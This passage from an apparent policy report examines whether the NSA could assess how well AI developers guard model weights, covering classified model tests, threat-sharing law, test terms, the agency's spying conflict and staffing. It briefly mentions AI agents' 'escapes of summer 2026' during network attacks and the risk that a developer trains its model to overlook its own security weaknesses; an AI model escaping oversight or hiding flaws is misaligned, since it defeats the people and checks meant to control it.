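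The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI developers about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, and the latest from 17 September. Officials were therefore choosing partners before they had settled the rules, and the program has dealt with at least one covered model. The list contains no security reviews of developers, but Protect Democracy had not asked for any.

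*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. It also says the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but names neither the models nor the sources. If that is correct, the tests have had more serious consequences than the word "voluntary" implies. It would not show that the NSA had rejected a model because its developer guarded it badly, since the model being too good at hacking would explain a rejection equally well.

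### The argument over secrecy

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test tasks, a developer could train a model to do well on them, or to fail them and escape the designation. Tasks based on real operations might show other governments how the agency breaks into networks. Hackers could use the names of the trusted partners to identify companies that already had a powerful new model and might guard it less carefully than its developer. The government also argued in its October letter that the names came from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence.

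These arguments apply much better to the benchmark than to the framework. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that the order classifies only the benchmarking and does not call for a classified framework. In August, a White House official seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October, the government was withholding the framework under an exemption for classified information. It may have classified the document in the meantime, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

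Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, and 27 other groups wrote to the president on 9 September, asking him to publish the standards and requirements and explain how the process worked (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Smaller developers would benefit from publication because they cannot prepare for a review whose rules only the largest companies have seen.

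The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. A badly designed benchmark might miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one by a month. The director has to consult other officials, which offers some protection, but they belong to the same administration and work under the same classification rules.

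CAISI's earlier work shows that testing can be more open. It published its evaluations of DeepSeek's models, including the security weaknesses it had found, so companies could consider them before adopting a model. In June 2026, after reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American AI technology, so he wasn't asking to exclude the NSA from testing. Publishing a model's general results while keeping the test tasks secret would meet most of his request.

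None of these proposals would let a bank or a Pentagon official learn how well a developer guards its weights. Even if the White House published all seven pages of the framework and the score of every covered model, the bank would learn only which models were best at hacking, and would still have to rely on the developer's own account of its security.

### The encryption scare

In the summer and fall of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, though the headline *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) is worded more strongly. It is unclear whether all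 three companies complied.

Secrecy probably helped here. The companies and the government kept the matter private for months, which gave the NSA time to prepare a public warning and specific advice on moving to safer encryption. An early leak might have led foreign intelligence services to pursue the same mathematics while most organizations were still unprotected.

VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Those officials would have learned from an assessment which of the three companies could keep the work safe. VandeHei describes only the request to pause, not any such assessment, and notes that the companies "secure and police themselves".

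## What a developer would have to agree to

The NSA would need an AI company's permission to assess whether the company can keep its most dangerous work secret. The agency already has agreements with more than 1,000 companies, but these cover trading information and using free services. None is known to include the terms an assessment would need.

### The agreements that exist

The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center vets prospective partners and signs nondisclosure agreements with them, which the NSA says "protect the privacy of each entity". The agreements do not appear to be public, but the way the partnerships work suggests what they allow. The agency can share unpublished intelligence, and a company can describe what it sees on its machines without worrying that an advisory will name it. According to Walter, partners can do what they want with the information, so the agreements probably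 restrict what partners say about a warning's source more than how they use the warning.

The free services for contractors have similar terms. The NSA (2023) wrote in a flyer about the services that all its partnerships are based on nondisclosure agreements. To enroll, a company signs a "DIB (defense industrial base) Framework agreement" (NSA, 2024).

The Defense Department has a standard agreement of the same name for a separate threat-sharing program. Under the public regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the department and the company agree to share cybersecurity information regularly and "to the greatest extent possible". More than 1,300 companies take part, according to a 2026 briefing on the website of AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals.

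Extending even this modest arrangement beyond the company that signs it requires an amendment. DoD's *Framework Agreement (FA) Amendments* (2024) lists optional amendments for subsidiaries, international business units, outside service providers and the supply chain. One lets a company share unclassified government information with a wholly owned subsidiary that also qualifies for the program. Trying to break into a subsidiary's servers would certainly require an amendment too, since even sharing a warning with the subsidiary does.

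None of these agreements is known to set a standard the company must meet or to let the government choose which systems to examine. They are also confidential, so customers and regulators would not see any findings.

### The 2015 law on sharing threat data

Companies that share threat data have some legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hacker's server or a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks the server. Its main protections are in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title:

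- A company that gives such data to the government keeps its trade secret protection and legal privileges.
- The government must withhold the data from anyone who files a public records request.
- Agencies may use the data only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing serious physical or economic harm, and prosecuting crimes such as espionage and trade secret theft.
- Agencies may not use the data to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it can inform cybersecurity regulations.
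- Companies can exchange the data with each other without breaking antitrust law.

The act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing data, but to be protected when sharing with the government, a company generally has to send the data through a system at the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate another agency to run a second system, but Congress expressly excluded the Defense Department and the NSA.

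An exception covers follow-up messages about an indicator that someone has already shared. If the NSA sent a developer the address of a hacker's server, the exception would probably cover a reply with what the developer's logs showed about that server. A developer that discovered a new attack and emailed the NSA first might not be immune from a lawsuit, though the act's other protections would probably still apply.

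The antitrust exemption does not cover every exchange that could help developers detect distillation. The agencies' September advisory urged AI developers to compare suspicious activity with their competitors, but the act does not permit exchanges of "customer lists". Two developers could presumably share a reseller's internet addresses, but trading the names of all their heavy users would be riskier, particularly since most of those users would be innocent.

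Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he still wanted Congress to add distillation attacks to them.

As of early December 2026, the act is in force until the 11th. It first expired on 30 September 2025. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026, through September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to the current date. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because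 he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech.

If the act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies had already shared. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the original expiry, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting. Most AI developers would be new to this kind of sharing, so the uncertainty probably affects them more than it affects established security companies.

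The act would also protect only part of an assessment. A flaw that examiners found in a server would probably count as an indicator, but a chart of which employees can read the model weights, or a finding that the company had failed to reach SL3, probably would not. The developer would need a contract to protect those.

### The terms of a real assessment

Suppose a developer asks the AI Security Center to assess whether it has reached SL3, the level at which a developer could probably hold off cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The Defense Department will receive the result. Lawyers for the two sides would have to settle at least eight matters.

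The developer would have to list every place that holds a full copy of the weights, including backups and any researcher's laptop. If it left out its training cluster, the examiners could not say that the company had reached SL3, because a thief could attack the cluster instead. Breaking into a computer in a foreign office, such as one in London, would mean complying with local law as well, even with the company's permission.

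**Which attack methods.** RAND's 38 ways to get at the weights include many that security testers rarely try. Each carries its own risk:

| Method | What could go wrong | What the two sides would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in over the internet | Customers lose service | Which machines are off limits, and at what hours |
| Sending employees fake emails | Someone gives up a private password | Whether to target only work accounts |
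| Offering an employee a bribe | The company fires someone for failing a test | Whether to give the testers an insider's access instead |
| Entering a building | A guard calls the police | Who can confirm at any hour that the test is genuine |
| Tampering with hardware | An altered device stays in use | Who keeps a record of each device and removes it |

Allowing only the first method would cause little disruption, but the Defense Department would learn very little about how well the developer can stop insiders, which SL3 security is supposed to do.

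**Real or decoy weights.** If the testers copied the real weights out of the building, they would create a second copy for foreign spies to look for. The testers could instead steal a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the model and with the same access controls. The size matters because part of the test is whether anyone notices terabytes of data leaving. Staff might guard a decoy differently, so the testers could also read a small agreed fragment of the real file, which would prove that they could reach it without giving them a usable model.

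**Customer data.** The servers that run a commercial model also handle customers' questions and documents, and a developer cannot simply sign away its customers' rights to these. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to the government, though how far this applies to chatbots is unsettled. Business customers may have contracts that promise confidentiality, which the 2015 act does not change. The safest course would be to fill the test servers with invented conversations. Where that was impossible, the examiners would have to stop when they came across real ones and delete whatever they had copied.

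Many developers rent their computers from a cloud provider, which would have to sign a separate agreement. A developer can let testers attack its own accounts, but it cannot give them permission to attack the provider's shared systems, which also serve banks, hospitals and perhaps the developer's rivals. Similarly, the 2015 act, as codified in the U.S. Code, authorizes a private company to monitor another organization's systems only with that organization's written consent.

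Security testers can face criminal charges if the wrong party consents to the test. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its defenses, including by entering courthouses at night. The sheriff of Dallas County arrested two of the testers inside the county courthouse. They were charged with burglary, but prosecutors later reduced the charges and then dropped them. The state had given permission for the test, but the county disputed the state's right to give it.

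But leaving out suppliers would be a serious omission. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos through a third-party contractor. If a provider or contractor refused to take part, the examiners would have to record the refusal in their finding.

**Who sees the findings.** The Defense Department needs to know whether the developer reached SL3. It doesn't need the list of weak passwords, which should exist in as few copies as possible. The developer could reasonably ask to correct factual errors before the result goes out, and perhaps for some weeks to fix the weaknesses, but not for the power to block it.

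A developer would also worry about who else might read the assessment. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that companies taking part in a different government program, a clearinghouse for software flaws, could have their vulnerability data subpoenaed later. An assessment could be subpoenaed too. If thieves stole a model a year after the examiners had warned the company, its shareholders' lawyers would want to see the warning. The developer would also want a promise that no other agency would use a bad result against it, for instance in a decision on exports.

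The agreement would have to say how quickly the examiners tell the developer about each flaw they find, and whether the developer may tell the manufacturer of the affected product. The developer can fix a badly set permission the same day, but a flaw in an operating system or a network device is up to the manufacturer to fix, and thousands of other organizations may have it too. The Defense Department's cybercrime center (DC3) already runs a voluntary program in which outside researchers find flaws in contractors' public-facing systems so that the contractors can fix them, according to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*.

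The developer must be able to halt a test that is damaging its systems. But if it can also halt the test unrecorded whenever the testers get close to the weights, the result won't show whether they could have reached them. One solution is to let either side pause the test for safety, record every pause and the reason for it, and issue no security level if the developer ends the test early. A few of the developer's employees would have to know about the test in advance so that they could tell the testers from a real intruder during the test.

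The developer would also want the government to pay for any damage, since a failed training run can waste millions of dollars. A federal agency generally cannot promise to cover an unlimited loss, because the Antideficiency Act forbids it to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. The developer would have to accept a cap on compensation, buy insurance or bear the risk itself.

### Why the NSA cannot go in uninvited

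The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. The government inspects some businesses, such as mines, without suspecting a crime, under statutes that authorize the inspections. Congress has passed no such statute for AI developers. Executive Order 12333, which sets the basic rules for US intelligence agencies, bars all of them except the FBI from physically searching premises in the United States without consent, with narrow exceptions. Court orders for foreign intelligence surveillance require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which an American AI company normally is not.

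The federal law against hacking exempts lawfully authorized intelligence activity, but the NSA would still need another law to authorize a break-in. Neither the statutes on the AI Security Center nor the 2015 act does so, and the 2015 act gives agencies no power to make a company provide information.

### An examiner that also spies

The best argument against letting the NSA do this work is that it is also a spy agency. Its signals intelligence staff sometimes exploit flaws in software that Americans use, and a developer that let the NSA's cybersecurity staff in would be showing its own weaknesses to the same agency.

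The conflict is slight for many flaws. The NSA gains little abroad from knowing that too many employees in San Francisco can copy a file. The conflict is serious when the examiners find an unknown flaw in a widely used product. For example, the developer's remote-access software might have a flaw that lets anyone log in, and a hostile country's foreign ministry might use the same software. The developer would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw immediately, but the NSA's intelligence staff would prefer that it stay unfixed for as long as they could use it to read the ministry's files.

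#### How the government decides

The government settles such disputes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017. According to the fact sheet on the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, the government either tells the company responsible for the product about the flaw or withholds that information for "operational or intelligence-gathering purposes".

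A board of officials from several agencies makes the decision. Fagan's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* lists four groups of interests that the board weighs: defense; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. The members consider how attackers might use the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether a fix is likely to work. They also consider the flaw's value to US intelligence agencies and how keeping it secret would affect the government's relations with industry. The board includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security, but the NSA has a seat and provides the secretariat.

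The process covers only flaws that are new and not publicly known, and the charter excludes mistakes in how someone has configured a device. Much of what examiners would find at a developer would therefore never reach the board, and only the agreement would govern it. Flaws the government obtains under nondisclosure agreements can also bypass the normal process. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this exception "problematic" in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, because such agreements are reportedly very common in this field. The Collaboration Center's partnerships also rely on them, although an agreement meant to protect a company's secrets need not stop anyone from reporting a flaw to the product's manufacturer.

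The NSA has a mixed record of disclosing the software flaws it finds. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that had gone through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the undisclosed ones were. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit. But The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used another Windows flaw for more than five years, through a tool called EternalBlue. The agency warned Microsoft about that flaw only after someone had stolen the tool. North Korean hackers then used the tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals in Britain.

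#### What the NSA says, and what a contract could add

Walter insisted in 2024 that the Collaboration Center's work with companies plays no role in American offensive cyber operations, The Washington Times reported. She also denied that working with the NSA makes a company more of a target, saying foreign hackers attack these companies anyway.

Walter's assurance may be true and still leave a developer uneasy. "Offensive cyber operations" usually means disrupting or damaging an enemy's systems, which is mainly the job of US Cyber Command. Collecting intelligence is a different activity, and the center's ordinary work already helps with it, since the NSA can follow up a partner's tip about a hacker abroad. A developer would want to know that the NSA would not use a weakness in the developer's own systems to collect intelligence. Walter gave her assurance in an interview, and it does not bind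 her successors.

The 2015 act provides a partial safeguard. Its list of purposes for which agencies may use shared data does not include breaking into foreign networks. But the act also leaves authorized intelligence activities unaffected, so a government lawyer could argue that the list does not restrict them.

A contract could go further and limit the findings to named examiners, forbid them to pass anything to the signals intelligence staff, and let the agency's inspector general check the access logs. The developer would have trouble enforcing these promises, because it would probably never learn that the NSA had broken one. If it did learn and sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent a court from deciding a claim of this type,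 the court should leave the parties where they stand, which would do little for a developer whose secrets the NSA had already misused.

A better clause would require the examiners to tell the developer about every flaw within a day and let the developer inform the manufacturer. The developer then wouldn't have to trust the NSA's internal rules, because the NSA couldn't keep a flaw open once the manufacturer had fixed it.

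Under this clause, the NSA would not use its most valuable secret flaws in the test, because it would lose them, yet a company at SL5 has to withstand attackers who have flaws like these. Testers can partly make up for this with a method called "assumed breach", in which the developer gives them the access that a secret flaw would have provided and they see how far they can get. That would test whether the company could detect and contain a first-rate intruder, but not whether it could keep one out. Leaving out the secret flaws would hardly matter for an SL3 assessment, because cybercrime syndicates and insiders seldom need them.

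### How free the consent would be

A developer could refuse an assessment without breaking any law, and NSPM-11 refers only to "willing" companies. But the government has other ways to hurt a company that displeases it. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary model tests, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

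Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On this reading, a developer that can lose its best product overnight will treat a government request as an order. Ropes & Gray had described a milder version of the problem before the action against Anthropic. The firm wrote that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once most companies join, and that those that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation.

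The administration says the program is voluntary, and that is a correct reading of the order. The Commerce Department acted under a separate law, and Anthropic is not known to have refused the NSA anything, so the episode is not evidence that the government punishes companies for declining an assessment. It does show how much a company could lose if it wrongly assumed that declining was safe.

The NSA could not fully assure a developer that refusal would have no consequences, because it does not control the Commerce Department. That promise would have to come from the White House or, better, from Congress. The 2015 act offers a model, since it does not allow agencies to make a contract conditional on a company's sharing threat data and creates no liability for companies that choose not to take part.

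Pressure could also make an assessment less useful. A developer that felt forced to sign could still bargain over the terms, and it would probably try to exclude the training cluster, insiders and anything else likely to embarrass it. The Defense Department might then receive a favorable finding that covered only the best-protected part of the company. People who think developers should have no choice would do better to argue for a law than to rely on consent that companies are afraid to refuse, because a law could set the same scope for every developer.

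### What developers have asked for

At least one developer, Anthropic, has asked for closer ties with the intelligence agencies. In its March 2025 recommendations for the president's AI Action Plan, it asked for classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry and new security standards for the computers that train and run AI models.

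NSPM-11 later offered some of this, including threat intelligence and help with vetting personnel. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum also tells agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, so that national security staff get the newest models sooner. The government therefore wants something from developers too, and a developer whose model the NSA is eager to use has a decent chance of getting the terms it wants.

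None of Anthropic's requests was for an assessment, but the standards could one day be the basis for one. Security clearances would also help, because employees without them could not read the classified parts of a finding about their own company.

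## Staff, skills and the 2026 reorganization

If a developer agreed to an assessment, the NSA would need people who could break into an AI company. The agency has lost about 2,000 employees since early 2025. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to red-team the top AI models, but he does not name a source. "Only" seems too strong, because CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations of its own. VandeHei is also referring to attacks on models, which take different skills from breaking into a company.

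### What is known about the two centers

The NSA classifies its budget and the size of its workforce, so it is unclear how many people work at either center or what the centers cost. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the AI Security Center's page on the agency's site, advertises technically superior talent but doesn't give a headcount, a budget or the chief's name.

In May 2026 Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, said the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was working with 1,900 private organizations, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. That is nearly twice the 2024 figure. Unless the center's staff has grown at a similar rate, each partner probably gets less attention now.

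The Collaboration Center has had at least three chiefs since 2023. Morgan Adamski left for a senior post at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, which shares a director with the NSA. The Record's *NSA’s Patrick Ware takes over as top civilian at U.S. Cyber Command* later reported that sources expected her to move to the private sector. Kristina Walter succeeded her at the center in June 2024, and the NSA chose Bruce Jones as chief in June 2026. Jones has held technical and operational jobs at the agency.

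Tahira Mammen became acting chief of the AI Security Center in December 2023, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a profile by the intelligence industry association INSA. She joined the NSA in 2005 through a program for mathematicians and spent more than a decade in computer network operations, so she has some knowledge of attack as well as defense. It is unclear whether she still runs the center.

### The cuts of 2025

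In early 2025 the Trump administration offered every NSA employee a deferred resignation, which would let those who quit by 6 February keep their pay for several months, The Record's *NSA employees offered deferred resignation, early retirement* reported. The agency then received an order to cut 8% of its civilian jobs, or 1,500 to 2,000, according to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*. That implies a civilian workforce of about 19,000 to 25,000.

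The NSA had lost about 2,000 people by December 2025, according to three sources cited in Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025). The agency had fired some of them, while others had quit or taken the resignation offer. Its total workforce was 39,000 in 2024, according to a Maryland state fact sheet, so the departures came to about 5% of all staff, or perhaps 8% to 11% of civilians if the state's figure includes military staff.

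The NSA's ability to assess developers' security depends more on which staff left than on how many. The order covered hackers and network defenders as well as administrators, but none of these accounts breaks the departures down by skill. A resignation offer appeals most to people who are close to retirement or can easily find another job, as good security engineers can. *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) reports that a former official told the Washington Post in September 2026 that the NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the departure figures.

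More departures may follow. Nakasone, the former director, told a conference in October 2026 that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately and only 10% was under 30 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). These figures cover many agencies, and the NSA's own staff may be younger. Otto also reports that federal employees in cybersecurity jobs could face significant pay cuts.

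The agency also went almost a year without a permanent director. The administration fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, and the Senate did not confirm his successor, General Joshua Rudd, until March 2026.

### Five mission centers

Rudd told the workforce in early September 2026 that he was replacing the NSA's directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. He gave the agency 30 days to start. Each center has its own chief, and a former official told Matishak that all five should be fully working by January 2027. Three months before the announcement, the NSA had chosen a permanent head for its Cybersecurity Directorate, which the plan replaces.

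The schedule is ambitious given the agency's record. Its last big reorganization, NSA21, began about ten years ago and was meant to take two years. Francis cites a former official who says the work is still incomplete, and Matishak found that current and former staff regard it as a failure. Another plan, from around the start of President Trump's second term, never went ahead. Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, reportedly know that the speed of the change will "break things", and they intend to make reversible decisions.

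Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. He is sympathetic to the NSA, having run it for almost six years, and he did not explain how the change would affect the AI Security Center, which he founded.

That center could fit into either the cybersecurity mission center or the AI mission center. In the cybersecurity mission center, its staff would work beside people who protect networks, and assessing a developer mostly involves the same kind of work. The AI mission center might have more machine learning experts, but much of its work will presumably be helping the NSA use AI. If its managers were also trying to get early access to a developer's new model, they might not want to send the developer's executives a bad security report.

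It is unclear what Rudd has decided. The AI Security Center was still issuing guidance on 20 October, after the changes were due to begin. Its web page, which uses the new name, still places it inside the Collaboration Center. But the wording there is still that the center "will be located" in the Collaboration Center, three years after it opened, so someone may have just added the new name to an old text.

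### The legal snag

Rudd has less freedom with the AI Security Center than with most of his agency, because section 6504 places it inside the Collaboration Center and bars him from closing it before 23 December 2027. He could move the whole Collaboration Center into the cybersecurity mission center without violating the statute. To break up the Collaboration Center, or to move only the AI staff to the AI mission center, he would probably need Congress to amend the statute first.

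Congress is unlikely to have specified a location for the center that the next director could change immediately. A lawyer for the NSA could argue that the law only required a director to *establish* the center there, and that a director did so, but this argument is weak. The more practical risk is that the center keeps its name and official location while its best people go elsewhere, and Section 6504 doesn't set a minimum number of staff.

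### The skills an assessment needs

An assessment at SL3 or above needs at least five kinds of expertise, and the NSA's record differs a good deal between them.

| Skill | What the examiners would do with it | Public evidence that the NSA has it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Get from an ordinary employee's computer to the weights | Strong: it has its own red team and an elite hacking group |
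| Attacking cloud systems and AI clusters | Find out who can read the weights while the model runs or trains | Limited: it publishes cloud security advice, but it is not known to have attacked a commercial training cluster |
| Hardware | Look for altered chips, hidden radio links and leaking signals | Strong: it wrote the government's emission tests and has tampered with equipment itself |
| Insider threat | Test whether an employee could copy the weights unnoticed | Mixed: it has long experience and some famous failures |
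| Machine learning | Understand how training and serving software handles the weights | Fair: it designs the classified model tests, but its specialists' numbers are unknown |

Some of the evidence of the NSA's hardware skills comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked in 2013. They describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding secret components before sending it on. People who have done this would know where to look for hidden components in a shipment of data center servers.

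Snowden is also part of the NSA's poor record with insiders. Another contractor, Harold Martin, took secret files home for about two decades, and prosecutors estimated the total at 50 terabytes. Frontier model weights also run to terabytes, so the NSA has experienced the kind of theft it would be testing for. It has presumably learned from these cases. But the FBI is mainly responsible for catching foreign spies in the United States, and another Pentagon agency does most background checks, so the NSA would need help assessing how well developers guard against insiders.

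Skill at hacking a foreign ministry also transfers only partly to an AI developer. A training cluster may have tens of thousands of chips on a specialized network, running software the company wrote for its own use. An experienced attacker could learn the system, but would need time and the developer's engineers to explain parts of it.

#### The hackers a developer would not want

The NSA's best attackers probably work in Tailored Access Operations, the group that hacks into foreign networks. Under Rudd's plan, the group will belong to the global intelligence center. A developer that wanted to keep its weaknesses from the agency's spies would insist on excluding these attackers.

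The new structure might make that easier. NSA21 tried to merge the agency's offensive and defensive staff, whereas under the new plan the elite hackers and the cybersecurity staff will answer to different chiefs. But a firmer separation would also make it harder for the examiners to borrow a specialist or learn the latest techniques, which would matter mainly for a finding about SL5.

#### Red teams

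Red teams are the obvious alternative. The NSA has its own and certifies those that the military services use to attack Pentagon networks. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, NSA testers broke into military systems with publicly available tools, which shocked the Pentagon into taking the problem seriously. These teams already know how to attack a working network without damaging it and how to report what they find.

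Congress has given some red teams protection from budget cuts. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 defense act forbids the defense secretary to eliminate certain "cyber assessment capabilities or red teams" without first sending Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The protected teams are those that support operational testing of Pentagon programs, which checks whether a weapon or system works under realistic conditions. It is unclear whether they include the NSA's own team.

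The rule preserves teams that already have a job. It doesn't add testers, and a team that spent four months at an AI company would leave some missile or aircraft program waiting. A service could also keep a team but leave half its posts empty.

### How many people it would take

Suppose the NSA examined five developers once a year, using 12 people for 16 weeks each time. That makes 960 person-weeks. Someone who works 46 weeks a year, after vacation and training, supplies 46 of them, so the NSA would need about 21 full-time staff. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

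| Arrangement | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, every year, 12 people for 16 weeks | 960 | 21 |
| The same, but every three years | 320 | 7 |
| Ten developers, every year, 12 people for 16 weeks | 1,920 | 42 |
| Five developers, every year, 30 people for 26 weeks | 3,900 | 85 |
| Five developers, 15 assessors permanently at each | 3,450 | 75 |

The fourth row is a guess at what a serious SL5 assessment would involve.

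European banking rules suggest that the first row is reasonable, if a little generous. The European Union makes its most important banks undergo a simulated attack at least every three years, and the active part must last at least 12 weeks. Sixteen weeks would leave about a month for planning and writing the findings. An AI developer changes its systems faster than a bank does, which is a decent reason to repeat the assessment every year.

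The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, with specialists visiting from regional offices. Two at each of five AI developers would come to ten people, which makes fifteen permanent assessors look like a lot. Resident inspectors could check every week whether the company was still following its rules on access to the weights, and call in a larger team when something looked wrong, but they couldn't carry out a full attack themselves.

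Residents would also help with surprise tests of how quickly a company reacts. Nakasone cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to others, compared with hours in 2018. If a company knew when the examiners were coming, it might watch its networks much more closely than usual during the visit.

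#### Why 21 people are harder to find than they sound

Twenty-one people are about 1% of the number who left the NSA in 2025. If each cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and travel, the total would be $10.5 million. The White House reportedly approved about $9 billion to speed up the spy agencies' adoption of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). On these figures, neither total headcount nor money is a good reason not to do assessments.

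The difficulty is finding the right mix of skills. A team of 12 might have four people who attack networks and cloud systems, two hardware specialists, two people who test insider and physical security, two machine learning engineers, an analyst who follows foreign hackers, and a leader. One team could complete almost three assessments a year, so assessing five developers annually would take two teams, or 24 people. Only four of them would be machine learning engineers, but the developers they assess would want to hire all four. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and frontier developers pay experienced engineers several times that.

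An engineer who hopes to work for a developer next year may also assess it too leniently. The NSA could bar its examiners from joining a company they had recently assessed, but fewer people would then want to be examiners.

Contractors could fill some gaps. The agency already relies on a private company for its automated penetration tests, and security firms employ people with security clearances who could join an assessment team. The NSA would have to check that a firm wasn't also selling its services to the developer being assessed. Finding a firm without that conflict would be hard because the field has so few specialists.

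### What else needs the same people

The classified model tests compete most directly with an assessment team for staff. In August 2026 Kosiba said that the NSA was talking to several companies about the voluntary testing program (Bennet 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). If five developers each submitted four covered models a year, and the agency put six people on each model for four weeks, the tests would take 480 person-weeks a year, or about ten full-time staff. These would be mostly hackers and machine learning engineers, whom an assessment team also needs.

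If model tests and security assessments needed the same staff, the tests would usually come first, because a developer is waiting to release its product and the government has only 30 days with it. Nobody has ordered the NSA to assess a developer's security, so a manager short of people could postpone that work without missing a deadline.

The encryption scare has added to the workload since the summer. Helping companies move to safer encryption requires mathematicians and advisers more than people who break into buildings. But advising thousands of organizations also takes up the time of the staff who deal with companies, and any developer assessment would need some of those staff to negotiate its terms.

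Cyber Command wants AI specialists too. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that the command's budget request for one program to use AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. The command and the NSA share a campus and a director, so an engineer could change employers without relocating.

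### How far automation would help

Automated tools like the one contractors already use could take over much of the network attack. If they did three-quarters of the four network specialists' work, a team could shrink from 12 people to nine. Five assessments a year would then take 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time staff, which is about a quarter less than with 12-person teams.

The saving is limited because most of the other jobs involve people and objects. Software can list which employees can read the weights, but someone still has to talk to them and find out why they have access. Software also can't open a server and look for a component that shouldn't be there. Automated attacks produce many findings, and an engineer has to decide which would let an attacker reach the weights. After the escapes of summer 2026, a sensible developer would want a human examiner watching any agent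 that attacked its network.

AI models could save more than this as they get better at hacking. The NSA has already used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of military networks, and a strong model might replace the fourth network specialist as well and shorten the 16 weeks. The best tool for attacking a developer might then be the developer's own model, but the NSA would have to trust that the developer hadn't trained it to overlook weaknesses in the developer's security. A competitor's model would avoid that problem, but if it ran on the competitor's servers, the competitor could see how to break into its rival. The NSA would have to run the model on its own machines, but Nextgov/FCW reports that a shortage of advanced chips has limited the use of the newest models on the spy agencies' classified systems.

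## Proposals to turn advice into assessment

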